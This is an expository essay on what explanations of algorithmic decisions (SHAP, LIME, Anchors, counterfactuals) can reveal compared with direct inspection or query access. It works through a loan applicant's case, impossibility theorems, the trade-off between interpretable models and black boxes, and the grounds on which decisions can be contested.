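# What explanations of an algorithm's decisions can and cannot replace in direct inspection of the algorithm

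## Explanations, inspection and the questions affected people ask

Organisations use algorithms to make decisions about people that officials, bank staff and recruiters used to make alone. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) lists many uses, including approving loan and credit card applications, selecting taxpayers for audit, granting or denying immigration visas and picking out neighbourhoods for police scrutiny. Some of these algorithms are formulas that a person wrote. Many others are machine learning models, where a computer has worked out the formula from records of past cases, such as whether earlier borrowers repaid. Both kinds take in facts about someone (inputs, or features) and return an output, often a score that the organisation compares with a cut-off.

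The affected person is the person the algorithm decides about. The decision-maker is the organisation that uses the algorithm and answers for the result. The decision-maker often explains a refusal, sometimes because the law requires it, but rarely lets the affected person examine the system. The field of explainable AI develops ways to generate such explanations, partly in the hope of giving people some power over decisions that go against them. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, doubts that explanations alone can do this. A loan applicant who is told that she had "insufficient credit history" and too much debt may understand the refusal, but she cannot verify the assessment, test an alternative or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. How much that matters depends on the kind of explanation she got and what she is trying to find out.

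### A loan rule and four kinds of explanation

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the following rule, counting income and debt in thousands:

Score = 50 + 0.5 × income − debt − 15 if the applicant lives in a listed district

The lender approves anyone who scores 55 or more. Ana's file shows an income of 40, a debt of 12 and an address in a listed district. Her score is 50 + 20 − 12 − 15 = 43, and the lender refuses her. Real credit models have more inputs and more complicated arithmetic, but this rule is small enough that anyone can check an explanation against it.

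One kind of explanation, feature attribution, gives each input a number for its share in the output. The best-known method is SHAP, which borrows a way of dividing a joint payoff among players from game theory. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) sets out its formula. The calculation starts from the average output over all applicants, then fills in the person's actual inputs one at a time and records how much the expected output changes at each step. The size of each change can depend on the order in which the inputs are filled in, so SHAP averages over all orders.

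If the average applicant earns 50 and owes 10, and 20% of applicants live in listed districts, the average score is 50 + 25 − 10 − 3 = 62.

| Input | Ana's file | Average | Points per unit | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 50 | +0.5 | −5 |
| Debt (thousands) | 12 | 10 | −1 | −2 |
| Listed district | 1 (yes) | 0.2 | −15 | −12 |

The attributions add up to −19, the gap between 62 and 43. The order in which the inputs are filled in makes no difference here because the rule only adds and subtracts, and the table assumes that the three inputs vary independently among applicants. If people in listed districts also tended to earn less, learning Ana's district would lower her expected income before her actual income was filled in, and the attributions would be different.

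Another approach is to replace the model with something simpler, called a surrogate, that behaves like it, at least for people similar to the one in question. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes two common methods. LIME generates made-up applicants close to the real one, runs them through the model and fits a linear equation to the results. The coefficients of that equation serve as attributions. For Ana's lender, LIME would recover 0.5, −1 and −15 exactly, since the rule is already linear. For a model with curves and interactions, it would give an approximation that holds only for similar applicants. The other method, Anchors, looks for a simple condition under which the decision almost always stays the same. In Ana's case, it could correctly report that the lender refuses everyone in a listed district who earns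 40,000 or less and has any debt.

Counterfactual explanations come from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. A counterfactual explanation is a statement of which changes to the inputs would have changed the decision. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have brought the loan. To find such a statement for a model f and a person with inputs x, they search for an alternative set of inputs x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

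λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the output the person wants. The left-hand term penalizes missing it, and d(x, x′) penalizes straying from the person's real inputs. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. For d, they suggest dividing the size of the change in each input by how much that input typically varies, then adding up the results. This tends to change only one or two inputs, so the explanation can be a short sentence.

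Ana is 12 points short of getting the loan, and any one of three changes would have been enough: earning 24,000 more, clearing her debt, or living outside a listed district. Which of these counterfactuals she is told depends on the method and the lender. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several, because a single one may point to a fact that is correct and that the person cannot change, when another entry in the file could have been amended.

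The last kind is the self-explanation, the reasons or reasoning text that a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) writes about its own answer. If the lender had a language model read Ana's file and draft both the verdict and the reasons, the letter might cite her debt as the reason. The model generates that sentence the same way as any other text, and nothing in the process guarantees that it is faithful, meaning that it reports what determined the output.

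### Models that people can read

SHAP, LIME, Anchors and counterfactual search are post-hoc methods, which explain a model's output after it is produced, without anyone having to read the model itself. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that when the stakes are high, organisations should instead build models that are interpretable from the start. A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and can misdescribe it, whereas a formula like the lender's is its own explanation, so the explanation and the model cannot differ.

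*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and questions whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black-box model. That is easier to accept for a score built on a dozen columns of figures than for a system that has to read free text or images. The paper's definition of a black box is still useful. It covers models whose calculations are too complicated for a human to understand and models that are proprietary. Ana's lender uses a rule that a schoolchild could apply, but the lender keeps it secret, so the rule is still a black box to Ana and its simplicity doesn't help her.

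### The old address, and what inspection would have found

The lender's file on Ana still has her old address, although she moved out of the listed district some time ago. With the correct address, she scores 50 + 20 − 12 = 58, and the lender's rule approves her.

"Earn 24,000 more" was true of the rule and the file, but it gave Ana no reason to suspect that her address mattered. She would have checked her income, found it correct and concluded that the refusal was sound. The counterfactual about living elsewhere would have helped her more. So would the attribution of −12 for the district, if she knew which districts were on the list.

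Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, discuss a similar case. A bank turns down Aisha's mortgage application because her debt-to-income ratio is too high, but the ratio it used is wrong, perhaps because its data are out of date. A counterfactual that named the ratio would expose the error, since she can work out the true figure herself. But such errors are more or less random, and no procedure ensures that the counterfactual she receives will involve the error. They conclude that the bank would do better to show her the record and ask whether it is right.

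Wachter and colleagues had been more hopeful. A decision-maker may hold tens of thousands of items about someone, and they argue that a counterfactual spares the person from vetting all of them by pointing to the data that affected the decision. This helps when the file is large, but not when the counterfactual points to a correct entry, as it did with Ana's income. It may then do some harm by giving her a reason to stop looking for errors.

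Inspection means directly examining the system or what went into it, so showing Ana her stored record is already a modest form of inspection. Each level of inspection would have given her something different.

The lightest level of access to the model itself is query access, which auditors call black-box access. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, define it as being able only to submit chosen inputs and observe the outputs. Freiesleben and colleagues propose a small version for affected people, called "what-if" access, which is limited to a set of relevant inputs that the person specifies. Ana would need only a few queries. If she entered her true details, she would see 58 and know that the lender must have used something else. Changing one input at a time, she would get 43 again when she entered a listed district, which would lead her to the address even if nobody had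 shown her the file.

She could also reconstruct the whole rule if the system returned scores and she knew that the rule only adds and subtracts. Four well-chosen queries would then be enough to work out its four numbers. Huang and Grote mention this risk, and the risk that outsiders infer private information, as reasons to cap the number of queries, though they would rather people had more queries.

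The next level is internal access, which means examining a model's weights (the numbers set in training), its internal activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an output) or its code. For Ana's lender, this means reading one line of arithmetic, but a neural network has a very large number of weights, and an affected person would need an expert to examine it for her.

Ana would look beyond the model, to the training data and design documents, to find out why living in a listed district takes 15 points off a score, whether that figure came from repayment records or a manager's hunch, and how old the list is.

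Papers define "white-box" access differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for full access to a model's weights, activations and gradients (which show how the output responds to small changes), including the ability to train the model further. It puts source code, documentation and training data in a separate class, "outside-the-box". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access, but notes that the training data is typically left out. An auditor who reports white-box access may therefore not have had access to the source code or the training data, so it is safer to ask exactly what she examined.

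These authors also disagree somewhat about how much queries can show. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur argue that every audit should have at least query access, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system. The results also match how the system would behave in practice, provided the system being queried is the one the decision-maker really uses. Casper and colleagues argue, in effect, that this minimum is too low. Auditors cannot try every possible input, so their findings depend on which ones they think of, and a system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased. Cen and Alur favour query-based audits but concede that queries cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much access is enough. All of these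 authors have professional auditors in mind, however, whereas Ana wants to know about only one decision, and a few queries can tell her a lot about that.

### Recourse and contestation

If Ana is told "you would have got the loan if you had lived outside a listed district", she could move house and apply again. This would be recourse, which means changing one's circumstances to get a better decision next time. She could also write back that she already lives outside a listed district. That would be contestation, which means challenging a decision already made as wrong or unlawful, so that someone reviews or reverses it.

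Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish recourse from contestation by what each presumes. A person who seeks recourse accepts that the lender was right to judge that she would probably not have repaid, and she tries to change both that fact and the decision, whereas a person who contests the decision holds that the lender misjudged her. If Ana treats her case as one for recourse and takes the advice about income, she has to raise her earnings by 60% to get a loan for which she already qualifies.

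Huang and Grote add that recourse assumes cooperation, while contestation is adversarial. An applicant seeking recourse takes the decision as given and trusts the advice. When she contests the decision, the decision-maker may well prefer that she not find the error. For recourse she needs to hear about things she can change, such as savings or qualifications, but the best grounds for a challenge are often things she cannot change, such as race, sex or age. Ana's address is unusual because it is useful for both.

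They also separate the evidence needed to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn the decision. A recent electricity bill would be enough for Ana to ask for a review. Under the lender's own rule, a rerun that comes out at 58 should be enough to reverse the refusal.

Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change for the future. Stewart thinks that explaining a decision and contesting it are different activities. The organisation chooses what goes into an explanation of why it made the decision, but the affected person has to direct the inquiry into whether the decision was correct. Ana's case gives some support to both views. She needed only one of the three counterfactuals, and she had no say in which one she got.

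### Six questions

Interviews can partly show what people want to know about a decision system. For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people with little or no background in AI, including job-seekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers. Each could ask anything about one of two systems, an algorithm that predicts employment or a health wristband for geriatric care, before voting on whether to adopt it. They asked whether the data were correct, which features the system considered and why, what mistakes it was likely to make and whether using it was right at all. Eighteen of their questions concerned the intention behind the system. One counsellor asked, "What are the options for correction?" Because the participants were judging a proposal rather than responding to a recent refusal, the interviews are better evidence of the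 range of questions people ask than of which questions matter most.

For someone in Ana's position the range comes down to six:

1. Was my data right?
2. Would correct data change the result?
3. Did the system use a forbidden factor, or a proxy for one?
4. Did everyone face the same rule?
5. Is the rule itself sound and lawful?
6. What can I do next time?

Ana can determine whether the data were correct by comparing the stored record with what she knows about herself, without anyone inspecting the model. To find out whether correct data would change the result, someone has to rerun the model or have query access to it. In both cases, an explanation can suggest what to check if it happens to concern the right input.

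The question about forbidden factors is harder to answer. A proxy is an input that stands in for another attribute. Huang and Grote give the standard example of postcodes, which can be a proxy for race in a highly segregated city. The lender's list of districts may be a proxy too, and a letter about income would not reveal it. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged this limit of their own method. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, using data known to produce bias against black students. Some of the counterfactuals for black students changed their race, which is evidence that race affected the prediction. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts the decision depended on. For systematic bias, they recommend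 large-scale statistical analysis over explanations of individual decisions.

Ana also cannot learn from her own case whether everyone faced the same rule. A blog post that shares its title with the article by Kroll and colleagues, *accountable algorithms* (2016), calls this property procedural regularity, meaning that decisions follow a rule announced in advance and applied consistently in all cases. The post says that techniques from computer science can often establish this when only part of the system is visible, by linking what the decision-maker discloses to what it keeps secret. If that works, someone could check the lender's consistency without publishing the rule, though the check would require more than a letter to Ana.

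A rule can be consistent and still be bad. Correcting Ana's address gets her the loan, but anyone on her old street with the same income and debt still scores 43, and their files are accurate. Determining whether those 15 points reflect a real difference in repayment, and whether the law allows a lender to count them, requires the training data, the design documents and a legal judgement about both.

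Counterfactual explanations are most useful for the remaining question, what to do next time. An applicant whose data are correct and who accepts the rule can act on advice such as "clear the debt". But the advice holds only while the lender keeps the same model, so Wachter and colleagues suggest that a decision-maker could commit by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period. They also warn that changing one thing in life tends to change others. For example, a better-paid job may mean a new career, which may also affect the model's decision.

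## Proofs about what an explanation reveals of a model

The attributions in Ana's table were easy to use because her lender's rule only adds and subtracts. An extra thousand of income adds half a point for every applicant, whatever their income. Many models trained on data contain curves and interactions, so the same change can affect applicants differently. Someone who receives an explanation of such a model has to infer what it would do with inputs other than her own, and researchers have proved theorems about when this is possible.

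### Attributions and the effect of a change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a model is a neural network or similarly flexible, an attribution of +10 for an applicant's income does not guarantee that earning a little more would raise her score, although she will probably assume that it would.

Their theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies two axioms, completeness and linearity. Completeness requires the attributions to add up, as Ana's did, to the difference between the model's output for the person and its average output over a baseline, which is a reference group or a single reference case. Linearity requires that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both satisfy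 these axioms. Integrated Gradients moves in small steps from the baseline to the person's inputs and adds up how much each input changes the output along the way.

A model with one input is enough to show the problem. Suppose the baseline value is 0, the applicant's value is 10, and two models run in straight lines between these points:

| Input | Output of model A | Output of model B |
|---|---|---|
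| 0 (baseline) | 20 | 20 |
| 9 | 27 | 33 |
| 10 (applicant) | 30 | 30 |
| 11 | 33 | 27 |

With only one input, completeness fixes the attribution at 30 − 20 = +10 for both models. The applicant gets the same explanation from both, but moving up to 11 helps her under model A and hurts her under model B.

Bilodeau and colleagues generalize the applicant's problem by treating it as a hypothesis test. She has two hypotheses about how the model behaves near her own value, for instance that the output rises or that it falls, and she chooses between them by applying a rule of her choice to the attributions alone. Her success rate for each hypothesis is how often she would be right if it were true and the model were the hardest one for her rule. Someone who ignores the attributions and always answers "rises" has success rates of 1 and 0, and someone who tosses a coin has 0.5 and 0.5. They prove that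 if the attribution method is complete and linear, the two rates can never add up to more than 1, so no rule for reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat guessing.

The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the baseline extends outside the neighbourhood the applicant is asking about, and a single training example outside it can be enough. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain, for any behaviour inside the neighbourhood, models that behave that way there and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. A model's behaviour near the applicant can then be held fixed while its behaviour further away is changed until the attribution equals any chosen number, which is how models A and B work. A linear model cannot be adjusted this way, and attribution methods generally describe it correctly.

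By the same argument, an attribution of zero does not show that the model ignores an input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical trials study that took SHAP values close to zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. A lender would make the same mistake if it cited a zero attribution for ethnicity as evidence that its model ignores ethnicity.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions may be more reliable on the models people really train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets, five of tables (including one of credit approvals) and three of images. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and took 20 cases. For each case they moved one input up and down by as much as a tenth of its range, recorded how the output changed, and checked whether the attributions would have predicted it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients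 were close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients, which depend only on how the model behaves near the case being explained, did much better on some of the tables but not on the images. The tables are the closer match to lending, so LIME's results are partly encouraging, but a user can't know beforehand whether it will work on her model.

Queries can do better. The applicant in the example needs only one: she enters 11 and sees whether the output goes up or down. It is harder to show that an input has no effect anywhere in a range, because a bump could lie between the values she tries. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate L, then n random queries over a range of width δ will detect an effect of size ε with probability

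1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and will never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance. But the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may vary together, and for ten inputs Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000. An auditor with automated access could manage that, whereas an applicant typing into a web form could not.

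The results so far assume a fixed model, but lenders retrain their models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) examines rankings of inputs by overall importance when two inputs carry much the same information, as income and debt-to-income ratio do. One training run may produce a model that relies on income, and another an equally good model that relies on the ratio. A ranking that matches each model must then change between runs, so a ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one of the models or list the two inputs as tied. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with the program Lean, and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging over 25 or more retrained models nearly eliminates the instability, but it means reporting ties.

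Given this result, the ranking can still be correct for the model the lender used, but "income matters most" may be an accident of training. An applicant who spends a year raising her income because of the ranking may reapply and be judged by a new model that relies more on her debt ratio.

### What one counterfactual can reveal

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies how much explanations can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. The auditor queries the model, gets an explanation with each decision, and wants to know whether one particular input, such as a postcode, ever changes the decision. If the model is a linear classifier, which approves people when a weighted sum of their inputs passes a cut-off, one query is enough when the explanation is the nearest counterfactual. Without explanations, the number of queries needed to learn such a classifier grows with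 the number of inputs.

Ana's income and debt show why one is enough. If the listed district stays in her file, she is 12 points short. Many combinations of higher income and lower debt would win approval, and the nearest in straight-line distance is 4.8 more income and 9.6 less debt (0.5 × 4.8 + 9.6 = 12). The shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so each input changes in proportion to its weight. The changes, 4.8 and −9.6, have the same ratio as the weights, 0.5 and −1, so Ana learns that a unit of debt counts twice as much as a unit of income, in the opposite direction.

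The counterfactual, an income of 44.8 and a debt of 2.4, lies exactly on the boundary, where half the income minus the debt is 20. So from a one-sentence explanation, she can work out the lender's whole approval rule for listed districts, which is to approve anyone whose debt is at least 20 below half their income.

This requires Ana to know that the lender is answering truthfully, which it may have reasons not to do, and that the model is linear, because on a curved boundary the ratio holds only where the path meets it. She would also have to know how the lender measures distance. If it adds up the changes, the nearest counterfactual is to cut debt by 12 and leave income alone, and Ana might conclude that income doesn't count. Wachter and colleagues suggest a distance of this kind, so their short explanations are easier to follow but reveal less about the model.

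The theorem also treats every input as a number that can change by any amount. If the district counted as a third such number, the nearest counterfactual would move Ana about four-fifths of the way out of the listed district and hardly change her income or debt. This would be useless to her as advice but useful to an auditor, because any change in that input proves that the model uses the district.

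Other explanations help less. An anchor gives a region in which the decision stays the same. In the worst case, a correct anchor can add no information beyond the decision itself, but in experiments by Yadav and colleagues, typical anchors cut the number of queries by more than half on an income dataset. For decision trees, which reach a result through a chain of yes-or-no questions, the explanation was the chain that led to the decision. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to the size of the tree. In practice, a tree with 1,030 nodes trained on credit defaults took 54 queries on average, compared with 905 for random testing without explanations.

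The auditor in these proofs always knows what kind of model she is dealing with. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) shows that what an explanation reveals can depend on this knowledge. Before an applicant gets an explanation, she knows the decision in her own case and perhaps the type of model, which leaves many possible models. The paper calls an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of decisions about other cases that was possible before. If a decision tree can be arbitrarily deep, SHAP values, imperfect anchors and ordinary counterfactuals rule out no such pattern. All three become informative if the applicant knows a limit on the tree's depth. Without that limit, no finite number of these explanations is informative.

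A counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest is an exception. It is informative even for very complex models, because it implies that the model refuses everyone closer to the applicant than that point. In Ana's case, the model would refuse every combination of changes to income and debt with a straight-line distance below about 10.7. Practical methods search for a nearby point without guaranteeing that it is the nearest, so their explanations establish only the model's decision at that one point.

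Their standard is strict because it counts only what the applicant can rule out with certainty. They leave open what she could conclude with high probability, and accept that explanations are useful for exploring data or finding bugs. Certainty about a single point may be all an applicant wants if she can hit that point exactly, but people rarely do. If Ana's lender used a very complex model and she came back earning 45.1 instead of 44.8, the explanation would not guarantee her anything.

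### Summaries for auditors and regulators

Professional auditors often use summaries of the whole model instead of explanations of single decisions. A common one is the partial dependence plot, a curve of the model's average output against one input, such as age. To draw it, the auditor sets age to the same value for everyone in a dataset, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other ages.

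*Model-Agnostic Auditing* (Hansen and Loftus, 2023) describes how such a curve can hide discrimination. If a hiring model's score rises with age for men and falls equally fast for women, and the two groups are the same size, the average curve is flat. The plot also covers only the inputs that the model receives, so a model that never receives gender has no curve for it, even if another input is a proxy for gender. The curve also depends on the dataset used to compute it. Hansen and Loftus simulated 2,000 job seekers whose experience depended on both age and gender. In the simulation, 63% of one gender applied but only 23% of the other. An auditor who used data on the applicants to examine a model based on experience alone would see neither the unequal experience nor the people who never applied.

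They conclude that auditors should doubt any method that uses only inputs and outputs when the parties have conflicting interests. That conclusion is rather strong for a short paper with one simulation, and they leave SHAP and LIME to future work. Averaging causes the flat curve, and an auditor can avoid it by drawing a separate curve for each person or group. The missing applicants are a more serious problem, because no number of queries to the model would reveal them. To find them, someone has to examine how the organisation collected its data.

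A regulator could also decide in advance what the summary must contain. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) models a regulator who oversees a lender but can understand only a summary of its credit model, in the form of a linear regression of the lender's scores on a few variables. She can either restrict the lender to a model simple enough for her to see all of it, or allow a complex model and require its summary to show the coefficients she wants.

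The complex model is better for the regulator if a few variables describe her disagreement with the lender more accurately than they describe her own ideal model. She should choose the variables that best describe that disagreement. Suppose an employer worries that a hiring manager's algorithm disadvantages women by penalising career gaps. A summary of how the algorithm treats college degrees may explain more of the scores overall, but it leaves the manager free to use career gaps as he likes.

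Blattner and colleagues tried this on about 300,000 US credit files with 518 variables. Each summary used five of the variables. The general summary used five chosen to explain repayment as well as possible, and the targeted summary used five chosen to predict whether an applicant belonged to an ethnic or racial minority. The approval gap in the table is the difference in approval rates between majority and minority applicants.

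| Lender's model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no restriction | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Linear with five variables | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.0 | 0.1031 |

The targeted summary almost closed the gap, and the model still predicted repayment better than the simple model. A partial explanation can therefore be very effective for someone who knows what to look for and has the power to impose terms. The people affected by the decisions have neither that knowledge nor that power. An average gap of zero also doesn't show whether the lender was right to refuse Ana.

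In the 2021 version of their paper, Blattner and colleagues argued against letting a regulator judge lenders by their results without examining the model. They argued that a well-meaning lender would protect itself against bad luck by turning away every risky applicant.

### What readable models cost in accuracy

An explanation that agreed with the model about every possible applicant would be a copy of the model. Any shorter explanation leaves something out, and the theorems show that the missing part may be what the applicant wanted to know. This supports Rudin's argument that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do catastrophic harm. Rudin gives examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision where readable models might replace black boxes. If the applicant in the one-input example could see the model's curve, she would know at once whether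 11 was better than 10.

Blattner and colleagues reply, in effect, that readable models perform too poorly. In their data, the simple model predicted worse and treated minority applicants less equally than the complex models they constrained. But their simple model was a linear regression on five variables, compared with one that used 518. People can read much more flexible models. A generalised additive model, for example, gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, so anyone can inspect the curve for income separately from the rest.

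How much accuracy readable models lose depends on the data. *Transparent AI* (2025) reports that they generally do about as well as other models where the relationships are simple or well understood, but that the gap may be larger with high-dimensional data and complex patterns. Loan and benefit decisions mostly rely on tables of figures and categories, which suit readable models better. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), generalised additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones. Their strongest competitors on tables are gradient-boosted trees, which combine many decision trees into one model and generally beat neural networks on such data.

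*XNNTab* (2025) compares black-box and interpretable models on seven tabular datasets, using a score on which 1 is perfect. The best black box beat the better of logistic regression and a single decision tree by 0.015 to 0.19. The gap was below 0.04 on four datasets, which a lender might accept, but on the dataset with the largest gap the black box scored 0.638 and the decision tree 0.448. Adding the paper's own method, a neural network designed to be interpretable, to the interpretable models removed most of the difference and left a gap above 0.02 on only one dataset, where it was 0.064. These figures come from the method's developers, and a refused applicant may still understand little of a network that specialists can interpret.

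*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison that found strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The paper itself compares 16 interpretable methods with one another on 216 real datasets. For predicting quantities, an advanced type of generalised additive model and a method that searches for formulas performed best fairly consistently. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower will repay, no method was reliably best, and the characteristics of a dataset did not predict which method would be. A lender that tries one interpretable model and finds it inaccurate has therefore not shown that it needs a black box. It would have to try several, and some of the methods that produce the simplest models take much longer to train.

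## Arguments and proofs about what would justify overturning a decision

An applicant could know exactly what a lender's model would do with every possible set of inputs and still not know whether its refusal of her application was correct. To get the refusal reversed, she has to show that it was a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues try to work out what evidence could show this.

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the decision-maker's own standards. For example, a bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and a school wants to fail students who cheated. Most disputes never reach a court, so the affected person usually has to persuade the organisation itself. An organisation that takes its standards seriously should overturn a decision when someone shows that it did not meet them. But this approach does not help someone who thinks the standard is unjust, for instance because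 the repayment records reflect past discrimination. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can contest decisions on such grounds, but leave those challenges to research on fairness.

### Mistakes about the person and mistakes nearby

A refusal is wrong in fact if the applicant would have repaid. Nobody can check this on the day of the decision, so the lender relies on probabilities. Suppose it approves anyone with more than a 90% chance of repaying. If 93% of people with the applicant's inputs repay, but the model estimates her chance at 88%, the refusal is wrong on the evidence, even if she is one of the 7% who would have defaulted.

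The model may also be wrong about people who resemble her, which is a weaker ground for complaint. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels, with the strongest at the top of the table.

| What is wrong | Their term | What can support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The decision, given what she would really have done | Normative contestability | Evidence the model never saw |
| The decision, given her true inputs | Epistemic contestability | Wrong input values, or conflicting predictions from equally good models |
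| A decision about someone similar | Somewhere contestability | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
| An estimate for someone similar | Somewhere inaccuracy | A LIME coefficient that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

Explanations appear only in the lower half, but they can still be striking. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on a German dataset of 1,000 credit applicants and let it grow without limit. The tree refused someone who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Most people would take this as a sign that something had gone wrong, and the tree was indeed poor. It classified about 68% of the test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct in about 70%.

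But the counterfactual does not prove that the refusal was wrong. If almost identical applications should get the same decision, the tree must be wrong about at least one of these two, though this does not show which. Perhaps the bank should have approved 1,344, or perhaps it should have refused 1,382.

The applicant can be right about the error and still lose. In a simple invented example, the model has one input, x, which runs from 0 to 1, and the true chance of repaying equals x. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is above 50%. The model's estimate is 2x until x reaches 0.5, which rises too fast, and then falls as 2 − 2x.

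| x | True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 26% | 52% | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.55 | 55% | 90% | Approve | Approve |
| 0.60 | 60% | 80% | Approve | Approve |

The applicant at 0.20 learns that she would have got the loan at 0.26. She objects, correctly, that such a small difference should not matter. But the mistake is the approval at 0.26, and a corrected model would refuse applicants at both values.

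LIME establishes even less. Near 0.60, it would correctly report that a higher x lowers the estimate, although people with a higher x are more likely to repay. The estimates there are very inaccurate, yet every decision within 0.1 of that applicant is correct. The theorem for LIME also requires its straight line to fit the model closely. Without a close fit, the lender could reply that a challenge to a LIME or SHAP explanation is a challenge to an approximation of the model, as Leonelli (2026) would expect, given *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*.

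Suppose the applicant knows a condition that really is sufficient for approval, and an Anchors explanation gives a condition under which the model almost always refuses. If enough people near her meet both conditions, the model must be wrong about some of them, though not necessarily about her.

All three theorems assume that the rule of thumb is sound. Often it isn't, and then the conflict proves nothing. For example, a lender may properly refuse a 17-year-old and approve an otherwise identical 18-year-old, and very high incomes may go with irregular self-employment and a lower chance of repayment.

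### Conflicting predictions from equally good models

Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start the process. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but make different decisions about the same person. This is called predictive multiplicity. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that such models are equally justified, so a person who would get different decisions from them has grounds for a challenge.

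Suppose a lender trains 100 models in the same way, and 35 would approve an applicant while 65 would refuse her. Nobody knows which answer her inputs really warrant. If it is approval, 65 models are wrong, and if it is refusal, 35 are. Either way, at least 35% of the models are wrong about her. In general,

chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share approving, share refusing)

A lender that picks one of the 100 models at random has at least a 35% chance of picking one that is wrong about this applicant. That probability applies to the random choice of model, so it does not follow that her refusal has a 35% chance of being wrong. If refusal is the correct answer, all 65 models that refuse her are right, including the one the lender used.

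The bound can never exceed 50%, so it cannot show that a decision is more likely wrong than right. It also doesn't depend on whether the lender's model was in the majority. If 90 of 100 models approve an applicant and the lender uses one of the ten that refuse her, the bound is 10%, the same as if 90 had refused her. She would do better to ask how many models approved her and how many refused her, which is what Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report. Agreement among the models also doesn't show that the lender's decision was right, since models trained on the same flawed records may all make the same mistake.

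They add three conditions: her inputs must be correct, the lender must have no good reason to prefer its own model, and it must draw the comparison models at random, without regard to her case. The reason the models disagree also matters. If all the estimates lie close to the cut-off, she may be a borderline case. If some are far above it and others far below, the lender can learn little from the models about people like her, which is a more serious complaint.

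Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, doubts that a better result from another system can justify switching to that system. To justify the switch, something about the case must have gone wrong in the original system, and someone has to find out what. This seems a sound objection to automatic reversal. A close split between models is still a good reason for a person to look at the file, because the lender cannot explain why it relied on this model when an equally good one would have approved the loan.

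### Wrong inputs and evidence the model never saw

The argument for overturning a decision is simpler when the inputs were wrong. It assumes that the lender's model decides correctly when it has correct data. If the applicant proves her true inputs, and the model decides differently on them, the original decision was wrong on the evidence. Ana is in this position once she proves her new address. The lender could then defend its decision only by denying that its own model is reliable.

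An applicant usually knows only the fields she filled in herself. The lender may also have a credit history with duplicate entries, or court records that belong to someone with the same name, so she has to see the file before she can correct it. In arguing that the file is wrong, she accepts the model, which she would dispute if she argued from multiplicity and accepted the file, so she can make both arguments only as alternatives.

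A decision can be factually wrong even when the file and the model are both fine, because the model never had the information that mattered. Freiesleben and colleagues call such information overruling evidence. If a detection system flags a student's work as cheating, she can show her professor handwritten notes, earlier drafts and the document's version history. The professor can consider these even if the system has no input for them.

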